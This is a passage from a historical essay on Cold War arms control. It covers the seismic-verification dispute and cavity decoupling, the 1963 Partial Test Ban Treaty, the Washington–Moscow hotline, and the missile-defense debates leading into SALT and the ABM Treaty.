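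When Soviet scientists finally agreed to examine the recordings, in November 1959, the two sides fitted different formulas to the same few data points. The American formula gave a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviet formula gave it 4.2. The Americans calculated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be at least as strong as such a test, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. Much of the difference came from readings at stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away, where the earth's structure weakens seismic waves. The Soviets left those readings out as misleading, and the Americans accused them of discarding valid data.

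Every scientist at these talks took his own country's side, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Barth found no instructions for the Americans to disagree with the Soviets, and no proof that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. The data were limited enough to support both interpretations, and each side favored the one that suited its government.

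The American numbers were badly wrong. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996) reports that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated what a good network could detect. Hardly anyone outside the Air Force could check its earthquake counts because they were highly classified. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the counts, but the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

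Soon afterward, in July 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, briefed him using the mistaken Air Force numbers, and Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". PSAC was supposed to check such claims, but it passed on a military error that weakened the case for a ban, which it generally favored.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Geneva experts had ignored deliberate cheating. He wrote that in a contest with the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage". At his suggestion, scientists at RAND worked out how a country might hide an underground test. Their theory, which the physicist Albert Latter presented in early 1959, became known as decoupling.

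In an ordinary underground test, the explosion crushes and melts the surrounding rock, sending out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure has dropped by the time it reaches the walls, so the rock gives slightly and springs back without breaking. Latter calculated that this could make the waves up to 300 times smaller, in which case the Geneva network might miss an explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

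Latter opposed a test ban, but Hans Bethe, one of its leading supporters, checked the theory and presented it with him at the 1959 talks. Bethe later wrote that the Soviets "seemed stunned". They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it, and one of them argued that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. Bethe's support is good evidence that the Americans had not invented the theory for political reasons, although Teller clearly had such reasons for asking for it.

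The theory was difficult to put into practice. Bacher told senior officials that hiding a ten-kiloton test would require a hole of about a million cubic meters, at a cost of $2 million to $4 million. A government developing nuclear weapons could afford that, but it would also have to dig the hole and dispose of the material in secret. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons and expected to build it in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it.

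RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* reported that experiments with chemical explosives in salt had confirmed the principle, and kept 300 as its best estimate of the reduction factor. The first good nuclear measurement came in 1966, when the United States exploded 0.38 kilotons in a cavity left by an earlier test and the waves were about 70 times smaller than normal. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded eight to ten kilotons in a cavity 74 meters across, but the waves were only 12 to 15 times smaller, and stations as far away as Canada recorded them. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concludes that the countries that worry the United States could not credibly hide tests of one to ten kilotons this way from modern instruments. Latter was therefore right about the physics, and the critics were right that the method was impractical for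 large tests, but nobody had the measurements to settle the question in 1959.

### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

After the Hardtack results, James Killian, then Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find out how much seismology could improve. Its members included Bethe, Latter and Romney. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reported in March 1959 that setting off a bomb in a cavity could shrink its seismic waves "by a factor of ten or more", but that only experiments could show how much more. The panel also thought that unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events in earthquake zones.

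The panel's most important recommendation was to pay for research. The United States had been spending only about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology, and the panel proposed about $18 million. Most of the world's seismic recordings were on paper at the institutions that had made them. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency took up the research as Project Vela, which helped set up about 125 seismic stations around the world with matching instruments.

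Vela researchers soon found that the official estimate of the number of strong, shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union was more than twice the real number. Other results were less encouraging. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt bed, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it. The explosion's real depth was about 350 meters, but seismologists who used standard assumptions about wave speeds placed it about 130 kilometers underground. Under rules the Soviets had proposed, an event that deep would have counted as an earthquake and been exempt from inspection.

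The first-motion test proved unreliable because background noise often hides the start of a wave. In the early 1960s, seismologists found a better test, which compares waves that pass through the earth's interior with slower waves that travel along its surface. When their interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody ever built the Geneva network. Most of this progress came too late for the negotiators, about ten years after Berkner's panel asked for the money.

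### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that would register above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, on condition that nobody conducted smaller tests in the meantime. Later measurements show that the limit would have been more unequal than either side knew.

| Basis for the estimate | Yield that produces magnitude 4.75 |
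|---|---|
| American estimate in 1960 | About 19 kilotons |
| Later data from Nevada | About 10 kilotons |
| Later data from the main Soviet site | About 2.5 kilotons |

Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, planned to settle the remaining questions at a summit in Paris that May. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. In July the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the United States demanded about 20.

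The Kennedy administration lowered the US demand for annual on-site inspections to between 12 and 20 in 1961, but the Soviet Union resumed testing that September with a huge series it had evidently been preparing for some time. Scoville had predicted this open break. Moscow then refused any inspections. It renewed its offer of two or three in December 1962, when Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made a test ban easier to settle. He believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had indicated that two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The United States later lowered its demand to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev did not raise his offer.

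A simple calculation shows how much the extra inspections would have helped. In 1962 American scientists expected 10 to 15 unexplained seismic events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 15, some of them secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site if there is one test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there are three |
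|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 percent | 52 percent |
| 7 | 47 percent | 88 percent |
| 10 | 67 percent | 98 percent |

Seven inspections were clearly better than three only if inspectors could find proof of a test when they arrived. They would have to search almost 80 square miles for signs of digging and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, thought in 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" chance of success. If inspectors at the right site found proof one time in four, seven inspections would catch a single test about 12 percent of the time, and three would catch it 5 percent. More inspections could still help deter a government that feared any risk of exposure, but the technical case for seven over three was weaker than the long dispute suggests.

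Both governments also had reasons for their positions on inspections that had little to do with seismology. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Kennedy promised not to use inspections to gather other information, but he needed a treaty the Senate would approve, and Republicans in Congress were already attacking him for reducing the number of inspections.

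### The Moscow treaty

A ban that left out underground tests was originally the idea of people who wanted testing to continue. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, urged it in early 1959 so that the United States could keep testing underground. Eisenhower proposed a version of it to Khrushchev that April, but Khrushchev turned it down because he wanted a complete ban.

A partial test ban found new supporters in 1962 at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. Brazil's delegate suggested setting underground tests aside for now, since the two sides were much closer to agreement on other tests, and the other seven neutral countries gradually agreed. On August 27 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). The draft for a complete ban included a 15-member international commission, monitoring stations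 and compulsory inspections. The draft for a partial ban needed no international machinery. The Soviet Union rejected both, the first because it required inspections and the second because it allowed underground tests.

In June 1963, after secret messages between the three leaders, Kennedy gave a speech at American University that called for less hostility and a new effort on the test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On July 2 he said he would accept a partial ban, and for the first time he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests.

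Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, an experienced diplomat, to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban first. The talks opened on July 15. The American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, who asked to meet his Soviet counterparts and learned that they were all away from Moscow or unavailable. Harriman gave up on a complete ban within days, and on July 25 the negotiators initialed a treaty very close to the partial draft of 1962.

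The 1963 treaty contains no verification provisions. It did not need them, because each country could watch for tests in the air, in space and under water with its own equipment, without sending anyone to the other's territory. The Geneva experts had agreed in 1958 that explosions in the air and the ocean were fairly easy to detect.

### The price of ratification

Kennedy wanted more than the two-thirds majority the Senate required, so he needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its lead "only through an energetic test program in all environments." They now set four conditions. The government had to continue extensive underground testing, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing and get better at detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy agreed. Glenn Seaborg, who had replaced McCone at the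 AEC and favored a ban, thought this may have won the chiefs' support but "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

Teller told the Senate that if it consented to the treaty, "you will have given away the future safety of this country." The director of Livermore also opposed it. The director of Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, supported it on condition that underground testing continued. Bethe called it a useful first step. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24, 80 to 19.

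The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout dropped sharply. But over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, and the superpowers went on developing new weapons. The treaty also did less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than Kennedy had hoped. The Nuclear Museum credits it with slowing that spread somewhat by making tests more expensive. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Diplomats did not finish a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

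### Why the leaders agreed in 1963

Fallout explains which tests the two governments chose to ban better than seismology does. In the spring of 1962, after both countries had conducted large test series, scientists warned that radioactive iodine might make milk unsafe. A partial ban dealt with this danger. It also removed most people's main objection to nuclear tests, which made it easier for governments to continue testing underground.

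The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to negotiate, but did not produce an agreement by itself. They spent the following winter deadlocked over inspections, and Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until late spring. His worsening quarrel with China probably helped change his mind. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to expose the Chinese as almost the only people who refused to cooperate on a popular cause.

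The experts made a partial treaty easier to accept by showing which tests a country could detect from outside. But they also overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes, which strengthened the case against a complete ban. Accurate numbers in 1959 would have made the Soviet offer of three inspections look much more reasonable. They probably would not have been enough to secure a complete ban, because the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing even if the United States could catch every Soviet violation.

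## The Washington–Moscow hotline

On June 20, 1963, five weeks before the test-ban negotiators initialed their treaty, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva agreed to connect their capitals by teletype, a machine that sends typed text over a wire. The agreement limited no weapons, but it was the first arms control agreement that the two countries made with each other alone. The link, soon known as the hotline, cost very little. Thomas Schelling had suggested a direct link years earlier, as had a magazine editor and a physicist, but neither government gave the idea much priority until the Cuban missile crisis.

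### Who thought of it

Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* dates preliminary discussions to 1954, but the Soviet proposal it describes was about safeguards against surprise attack, a much broader subject. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the idea of a link was raised unsuccessfully as early as 1958. Peter George's *Red Alert*, a novel about a nuclear war caused by miscommunication between Washington and Moscow, was published that same year. According to IEEE-USA InSight, several people suggested a direct link after the book appeared. Schelling later credited the novel with making governments more aware of the need for one.

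The earliest proposal with a firm date is an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, published in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on March 20, 1960. According to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990), the magazine's editor, Jess Gorkin, asked the two leaders to set up a telephone line, open 24 hours a day with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. Thousands of readers wrote in support. Gorkin also appealed personally to Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev, and all three publicly backed the idea.

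Schelling proposed the hotline to Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department, who convinced the head of the planning staff, Gerard Smith. Thacher places these conversations in 1961, but Smith had held that job under Eisenhower and left it in January of that year, so they probably took place earlier. Leo Szilard also has a claim to the idea, since Physics Today reports that he urged a telephone line between the Kremlin and the White House in the early 1960s, when he was trying to negotiate with Khrushchev directly.

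The dated evidence does not support Miller's description of Schelling as the father of the hotline. Gorkin's letter may well have come first, and someone had apparently raised the idea two years before that. Schelling's advantage was that he could reach people who drafted American proposals.

### Why nobody built it before 1962

The idea had reached the Kennedy administration by April 1961. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) judged that a link would be most useful if a single missile or bomber escaped control. The other side would probably believe a warning, since a country planning a surprise attack would not launch one weapon and then call to warn about it.

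The link might also help with a false alarm. In a draft of the memo, the CIA analysts wrote that the president should tell Khrushchev what had aroused American suspicions and that American bombers were taking off as a precaution. Just asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking would produce a worthless answer. If an attack was under way, Khrushchev might call it off. If not, he would probably understand why the bombers were in the air, and could put his own forces on alert instead of striking first in a panic. Schelling had worried about the same spiral of fear in his writing on surprise attack.

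The analysts also saw serious drawbacks. Khrushchev might be away from the Kremlin, and a leader often could not explain at once what his own forces were doing. He could only promise that his intentions were peaceful, which an attacker would also do. Governments also bluff in a crisis, and a direct line would let one leader demand answers that the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might, for example, call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union.

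The CIA also expected the link to cause problems with allies. It thought China would be suspicious, and that the West German and French leaders, Konrad Adenauer and Charles de Gaulle, would fear that the superpowers were deciding NATO matters without them. The draft memo had suggested that consulting NATO beforehand could prevent most of this trouble, but the final version left that out.

Some State Department officials did not want the president talking to Khrushchev without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, an anticommunist group, organized a letter-writing campaign of its own. According to Thacher, the Soviet Union would discuss a link only as part of general disarmament.

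The idea therefore entered diplomacy as a small part of two plans for general and complete disarmament. The American plan was an outline of a treaty, which a United Nations report dates to April 18, 1962. It called for "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, and the Soviet Union amended its own draft treaty on July 16 to include a similar measure. Complete disarmament was a remote prospect, so a communications link that depended on it was unlikely to come soon.

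A week after the Soviet amendment, a reporter asked whether the president was making progress toward a direct telephone line for emergencies. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he had not arranged one and that communications were not the problem: "We understand each other, but we differ." At the time, the State Department had no direct line to its embassy in Moscow and relied on commercial cable and radio, according to *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*.

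### Letters during the Cuban missile crisis

Three months later, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate over the missiles in Cuba through these slow channels. Official messages typically took about six hours to arrive, and *Time* reported that some exchanges took up to seven. The worst delay was to Khrushchev's first settlement offer, which was about 3,000 words long. *In Case of Emergency*, a history of the hotline, says the Americans needed more than 12 hours to process it. By then a tougher message had arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter reflected Soviet policy.

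Both governments looked for faster routes. They passed some messages through television correspondents, and Khrushchev announced on public radio that he was withdrawing the missiles. The reported delays are approximate, partly because some cover only delivery while others include decoding and translation.

The later hotline could send 66 words a minute, so it would have transmitted Khrushchev's 3,000-word first letter in about 45 minutes. The Americans would still have had to translate it, but Kennedy might have been able to answer it before the second arrived. Even with a faster connection, he would not have known why the two letters disagreed. Some White House advisers thought better communications could have averted the crisis altogether, but that seems unlikely because Khrushchev had sent the missiles to Cuba in secret and would probably not have disclosed them over the hotline.

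### Ten months to a working link

After the crisis, the United States proposed the link again, this time in a working paper on preventing accidental war. The paper warned that a government might respond too quickly and too strongly if it misread its opponent's actions in a crisis. The following table shows how long each step took.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 1962 | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal of the missiles | |
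| December 12, 1962 | The United States submits its working paper | 45 |
| April 5, 1963 | The Soviet Union accepts the proposal for a link | 114 |
| June 20, 1963 | The two countries sign the agreement | 76 |
| August 30, 1963 | The link begins operating | 71 |

The Soviet acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban crisis. Miller takes this account from the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the American negotiators' instructions at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The two delegations worked out the details of the link separately from the disarmament talks, in 19 meetings between May 6 and June 20.

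The agreement reserved the link for emergencies. Each government promised to maintain the equipment on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not require either government to use the link. Taylor and Bean (2022) suggest in *Close Calls* that this was a compromise, because both governments worried that a hotline might weaken deterrence. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward."

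### How the hotline worked

The negotiators chose written messages instead of the telephone Gorkin had wanted, although films often show a red telephone. On a call, an interpreter working quickly could make a mistake, and a leader speaking without preparation could say something he regretted. Time magazine reported that Kennedy was afraid a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. Writing gave both sides time to translate a message and consult advisers, and it left an exact record.

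The main cable circuit ran about 4,800 miles, from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' service messages. It was also the backup if the cable failed (copy of the agreement in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Each leader wrote in his own language and the other side translated, so the United States sent Moscow machines that printed the Latin alphabet, and the Soviet Union sent Washington East German machines that printed Cyrillic.

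The link protected its messages with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. A teletype represents each letter by five binary digits. If A is 11000 and the next five digits of the key are 01101, the machine reverses each digit of the letter where the key has a 1 and sends 10101. The receiving machine does the same with its copy of the key and gets 11000 back. An eavesdropper who intercepts 10101 learns nothing about the letter, because any other letter could have produced it with a different key. Each country delivered its key tapes through its embassy. The method was already well known, so neither government had to reveal its more secret encryption machines.

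The American terminal was in the Pentagon. The president would telephone his message to operators there, who would type, encrypt and send it, according to *Hotline Established Between Washington and Moscow*. Washington's first test message was the "quick brown fox" typing exercise, which contains every letter of the alphabet. A Soviet diplomat later asked what it meant. The two sides then took turns testing the link every hour, with the Americans sending passages from Shakespeare and the Soviets sending Chekhov.

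The cable needed its backup. In April 1965 a Danish bulldozer operator reportedly cut it near Copenhagen, and a month later a fire in a Maryland manhole knocked out one of the circuits. A Finnish farmer also plowed through the cable.

### The war of June 1967

The two governments first used the hotline officially after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, according to Taylor and Bean. They first used it during a military conflict in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbors. The United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported the Arab states, but neither superpower wanted to fight the other. Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote first and urged President Johnson to help end the war. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages. Johnson used some of his to explain that American military movements in the region were not directed against the Soviet Union, much as the CIA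 analysts had imagined six years earlier.

The exchange became dangerous on June 10. Johnson had passed on word that Israel was ending its operations in Syria, and Kosygin replied that this was "not borne out." He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe." Johnson ordered American warships closer to the Syrian coast. Israel finished capturing the Golan Heights the same day and was ready to stop fighting, which helped end the crisis.

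The hotline let Johnson and Kosygin quickly tell each other that they wanted a ceasefire, but it also carried the most alarming threat of the crisis. Miller cites research by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who found that the leaders did not take account of an important meeting between diplomats because news of it traveled more slowly than their hotline messages. Thacher argues that leaders' use of the link in this and later crises shows that it helped deter war. Their use of it is good evidence that they found it valuable, but it does not show that a war would have started without it.

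### What the early proposals achieved

The Cuban crisis led to the adoption of an idea that people had already developed. Before the crisis, Kennedy saw no need for a direct line, and the Soviet Union would discuss one only alongside disarmament. Within six months of it, both had changed their positions. The written proposals of 1962 gave American officials a starting point, and because both governments had made them, neither had to concede anything to the other.

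This preparation probably saved only a few weeks. The 12-hour wait for Khrushchev's letter had made the need for a faster link obvious, and a magazine editor had thought of the solution without secret information or training in strategy. Officials starting from nothing could have written a similar proposal soon after the crisis. The Soviet Union took nearly four months to accept, which was the longest step, and there is little reason to think that earlier American work shortened it. Negotiators then had to settle the cable route, the equipment and the division of costs. The earlier debate may have helped most by giving officials time to consider the objections, although it is unclear whether anyone used the CIA's analysis in the negotiations.

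The hotline was inexpensive but politically difficult. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party criticized the Kennedy administration for opening a hot line with "a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend." France, still under de Gaulle, agreed to its own link with Moscow in 1966, and Britain did so in 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Before October 1962, a president could easily foresee trouble with allies and political opponents from a hotline, while the danger of slow messages was only a possibility.

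Schelling's most original reason for wanting a link was that leaders would need one after a war had started. He thought a nuclear war would most likely begin by accident or against both sides' wishes, and that stopping it would be harder and more important than anything a modern government had attempted. Governments built the part of his idea that needed the least expertise, and the resulting hotline was badly suited to stopping a war. According to Miller, the strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that even the improved version could not keep working through a nuclear exchange.

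Schelling wrote in 1965 that the hotline was "not a great idea, just a good one." By 1984 he was disappointed that it had not led to more preparations for calming a crisis. The two countries had made some progress in September 1971, when they agreed to add satellite links and to notify each other of nuclear accidents. They negotiated these agreements during SALT. Gerard Smith, who had supported the idea of a hotline at the State Department, led the American delegation.

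## SALT and the ABM Treaty, 1967–1972

By late 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara opposed building a missile defense for American cities, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one and the Soviet Union had started building its own around Moscow. Less than six years later, the two countries signed a treaty that almost banned such defenses, following reasoning that strategists had worked out around 1960. The same reasoning applied just as strongly against MIRVs, and many experts warned about them, but SALT did not limit them.

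### McNamara's change of mind

In his first years at the Pentagon, McNamara took seriously the goal of limiting damage from a nuclear war, and he funded research on Nike-X, an Army missile defense system. His analysts then found that the Soviet Union could overcome such a defense by adding missiles, which would cost less than the defense. He came to agree with the American scientists at Pugwash that neither country would gain from building missile defenses.

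President Lyndon Johnson had political reasons to seek a treaty limiting missile defenses. The historian John Maurer writes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that Johnson wanted to avoid the cost of a race in missile defenses while he was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programs. Johnson also feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States alone gave up missile defense, and a treaty would protect him from that. In January 1967 he wrote to Premier Alexei Kosygin to propose talks, warning that a Soviet defense would push the United States to build more offensive missiles. Kosygin agreed in principle to an exchange of views, but he told reporters in London that defenses saved lives and did not cause arms races.

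The two leaders met in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. McNamara explained how each side's weapons provoked the other side to build more. Kosygin was not prepared to discuss the subject, and McNamara's claim that offensive weapons were a better buy than defensive ones shocked him. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, explains the failure more simply: the Politburo had not authorized Kosygin to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles first. However sound his reasoning was, McNamara was asking the side that was behind to stop. He had recently estimated that the Soviets would have at most about 550 land-based launchers by mid-1968, roughly half the American total.

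In a speech on September 18, 1967, McNamara made much the same case against an arms race, then announced that the United States would build a missile defense anyway. The thin system, later named Sentinel, was meant to protect the country from China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in June. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had warned that deployment would make the arms race harder to control. When it lost that argument, it recommended telling Moscow privately that the system was aimed at China and would stay small. McNamara had accepted the theory of strategic stability, but he could not act on it without a Soviet agreement to show the military and Congress.

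### The negotiating position of 1968

American officials started serious work on a proposal in the spring of 1968 and finished in August. ACDA circulated a draft in April, and its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, chaired the working group that revised it. Several of the officials had been studying arms control for years. Morton Halperin, who led much of the Pentagon's civilian work, had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Thomas Schelling. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he had begun studying arms control at Harvard at 22 and moved to the Pentagon at 28. Raymond Garthoff had coordinated arms control matters at the State Department from 1961 to 1967, according to CISSM (2019), a research center at the University of Maryland.

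The Joint Chiefs of Staff required any agreement to keep the United States ahead in numbers, leave it free to modernize its weapons, and provide some means of verification besides American intelligence. The draft fully met only the second condition. At a meeting on August 7, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the other officials that their job was to find out how to reach a safe agreement, not to look for reasons why it was impossible.

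The proposal they approved a week later would freeze the number of land-based missile launchers and missile submarines, ban mobile land-based missiles, and allow each country the same fixed number of ABM launchers. It relied mainly on satellites for verification and did not limit aircraft or MIRVs. The agreements of 1972 were similar on most of these points, which is good evidence that the preparatory work had a lasting influence.

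Leaving MIRVs out of the U.S. position helped win over the Joint Chiefs. According to Kieninger, Johnson and Rusk seem to have been willing to ban MIRVs but thought that mentioning a ban would provoke outright military resistance. The United States first flight-tested a MIRV on August 16, and the chiefs then approved the position. A ban remained possible because the delegation was instructed to consult Washington if the Soviets offered to halt MIRV tests.

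The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia on August 20 then postponed the talks. In October Fisher urged Rusk to seek talks immediately. He predicted that a new administration would delay them for months and that MIRV tests in the meantime might make them fail. Rusk declined to send this advice to the president. Johnson still hoped for a summit after the November election, but President-elect Richard Nixon let Moscow know that he would not be bound by its results.

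General Royal Allison, who had organized the Joint Chiefs' staff for the talks, told WGBH that the chiefs kept the group together because they expected negotiations eventually. For a time he held jobs in both Honolulu and Washington. The talks opened more than a year late, after Nixon's officials had reviewed the American position from the beginning.

### The public debate over missile defense

Meanwhile, the argument over missile defense had moved out of secret committees. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had both advised the government on missile defense, published an article in *Scientific American* explaining why Sentinel would be easy to defeat. They based their argument on physics that readers could check.

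Sentinel's long-range interceptor, Spartan, would explode a nuclear warhead in space near an incoming missile. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon shaped like a warhead can travel alongside the attacker's real one. The attacker can also hide the warhead in chaff, clouds of thin wire that reflect radar. If the defender waits until the objects reach the atmosphere, the air slows the balloons and wire and exposes the warhead. But the short-range interceptor, Sprint, then has only seconds to hit it and can protect only a small area. The attacker can also set off a nuclear explosion high above the defense, which disturbs the air enough to block radar.

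Decoys let an attacker cheaply saturate a defense by sending more objects than it can shoot at. Suppose an attacker fires 20 missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine balloon decoys, and the defender has 100 interceptors that never miss. If the defender cannot tell the 200 objects apart, it will stop about ten warheads and let ten through. The attacker can double the number of objects by adding balloons, but the defender then needs 100 more interceptors to stop the same share of warheads. Garwin and Bethe thought that even China could use such methods, so they doubted that the system would do the limited job McNamara had given it.

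On March 14, 1969, Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would first protect missile silos and later expand to 12 sites. This partly answered Garwin and Bethe's criticism. Silos can survive a near miss, so a defense can wait until the atmosphere has stripped away the decoys, and it succeeds even if it saves only some of the missiles. But Safeguard used much of Sentinel's equipment, including a few large radars. These were far easier to destroy than the silos, so an attacker could blind a whole site by hitting the radars first.

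Senators heard from scientists on both sides that spring. Carl Kaysen, formerly Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, asked the Senate Foreign Relations Committee whether policy should determine which weapons to build or the other way around. Paul Nitze and former Secretary of State Dean Acheson organized a committee to support Safeguard. Its interns were three of Albert Wohlstetter's graduate students, including Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze.

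Wohlstetter argued with George Rathjens, an MIT weapons analyst, about how many of 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive if the Soviet Union attacked in the mid-1970s. Rathjens testified that about a quarter would survive even if the Soviet Union built as many large SS-9 missiles as the Pentagon feared and fitted them with accurate MIRVs. Wohlstetter replied that about 5 percent would. They disagreed mainly about how much blast a silo could withstand and whether the Soviet Union could quickly replace missiles that failed during the attack.

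In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America reviewed the dispute at Wohlstetter's request and mostly sided with him on the calculations. His opponents objected that it had ignored whether Safeguard was a good idea. The objection was fair, because his numbers did not show that Safeguard would work. ACDA calculated in 1969 that 400 SS-9s, each carrying eight warheads, could send 3,200 at the Minuteman force, while Safeguard would have only a few hundred interceptors. If Wohlstetter was right about the danger to the silos, a ban on MIRVs would have protected them better than Safeguard.

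In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard's deployment while continuing research. Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote against it. Nixon called this a major victory, but the vote also showed the Pentagon that Congress would probably not pay for all 12 sites.

### How the talks worked

In meetings recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, Gerard Smith, the new director of ACDA and head of the SALT delegation, laid out three ways to begin the talks. The United States could explore Soviet views without making a proposal, propose limits that excluded MIRVs, or propose limits that included them. Smith wanted a comprehensive proposal. Nixon told him to explore Soviet intentions without presenting the full range of American options, and the first session began that way in Helsinki on November 17, 1969.

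Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, controlled preparations for SALT through the Verification Panel, which began meeting in July 1969. The Defense Department's official history describes the panel as the main forum for discussing negotiating positions. The CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970) records a December 1970 session that Kissinger chaired, attended by the attorney general, the president's science adviser, and officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and ACDA. The panel's staff examined what American intelligence could detect, then combined possible limits into packages. A paper in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* criticizes this approach for treating SALT as a scientific problem when the Soviet Union treated it as a political process.

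The delegation was unusually experienced. Nitze represented the secretary of defense, General Allison represented the Joint Chiefs, and Llewellyn Thompson had twice been ambassador to Moscow. Harold Brown, a physicist, had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and advised the test-ban negotiators. Garthoff was the delegation's executive officer. In the spring of 1970, when Washington still had no agreed position, he consulted all the departments and wrote an 82-page paper in three days. Its four options ranged from allowing MIRVs and a nationwide missile defense, which the Joint Chiefs favored, to banning both, which the State Department and ACDA wanted.

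Nixon did not trust his chief negotiator. Before the talks began, he invited Nitze to report to him privately on anything Nitze disapproved of, but Nitze refused. Kissinger had opened his own channel to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, in February 1969. He used it to link SALT to other subjects, especially Vietnam, where Nixon wanted Soviet help. The delegation assured its Soviet counterparts that there was no such link.

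In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each country's missile defenses to its capital, and the Soviet delegation quickly agreed. The proposal suited the Soviet Union, which already had a system around Moscow. But Congress was unlikely to pay for nuclear-armed interceptors around Washington, and the American sites under construction were beside missile fields. American officials therefore spent much of the next two years trying to change their own offer. In January 1971 Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system while the United States built three sites to protect missiles. The American delegation later asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, then two to one.

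The Soviet Union had also offered in June 1970 to sign a separate treaty on missile defense. Kissinger refused because he wanted to use American defenses to bargain for limits on Soviet missiles. In May 1971, he and Dobrynin reached a compromise that combined a treaty on defenses with some restraint on offensive weapons. The delegation then had to work out what those terms meant.

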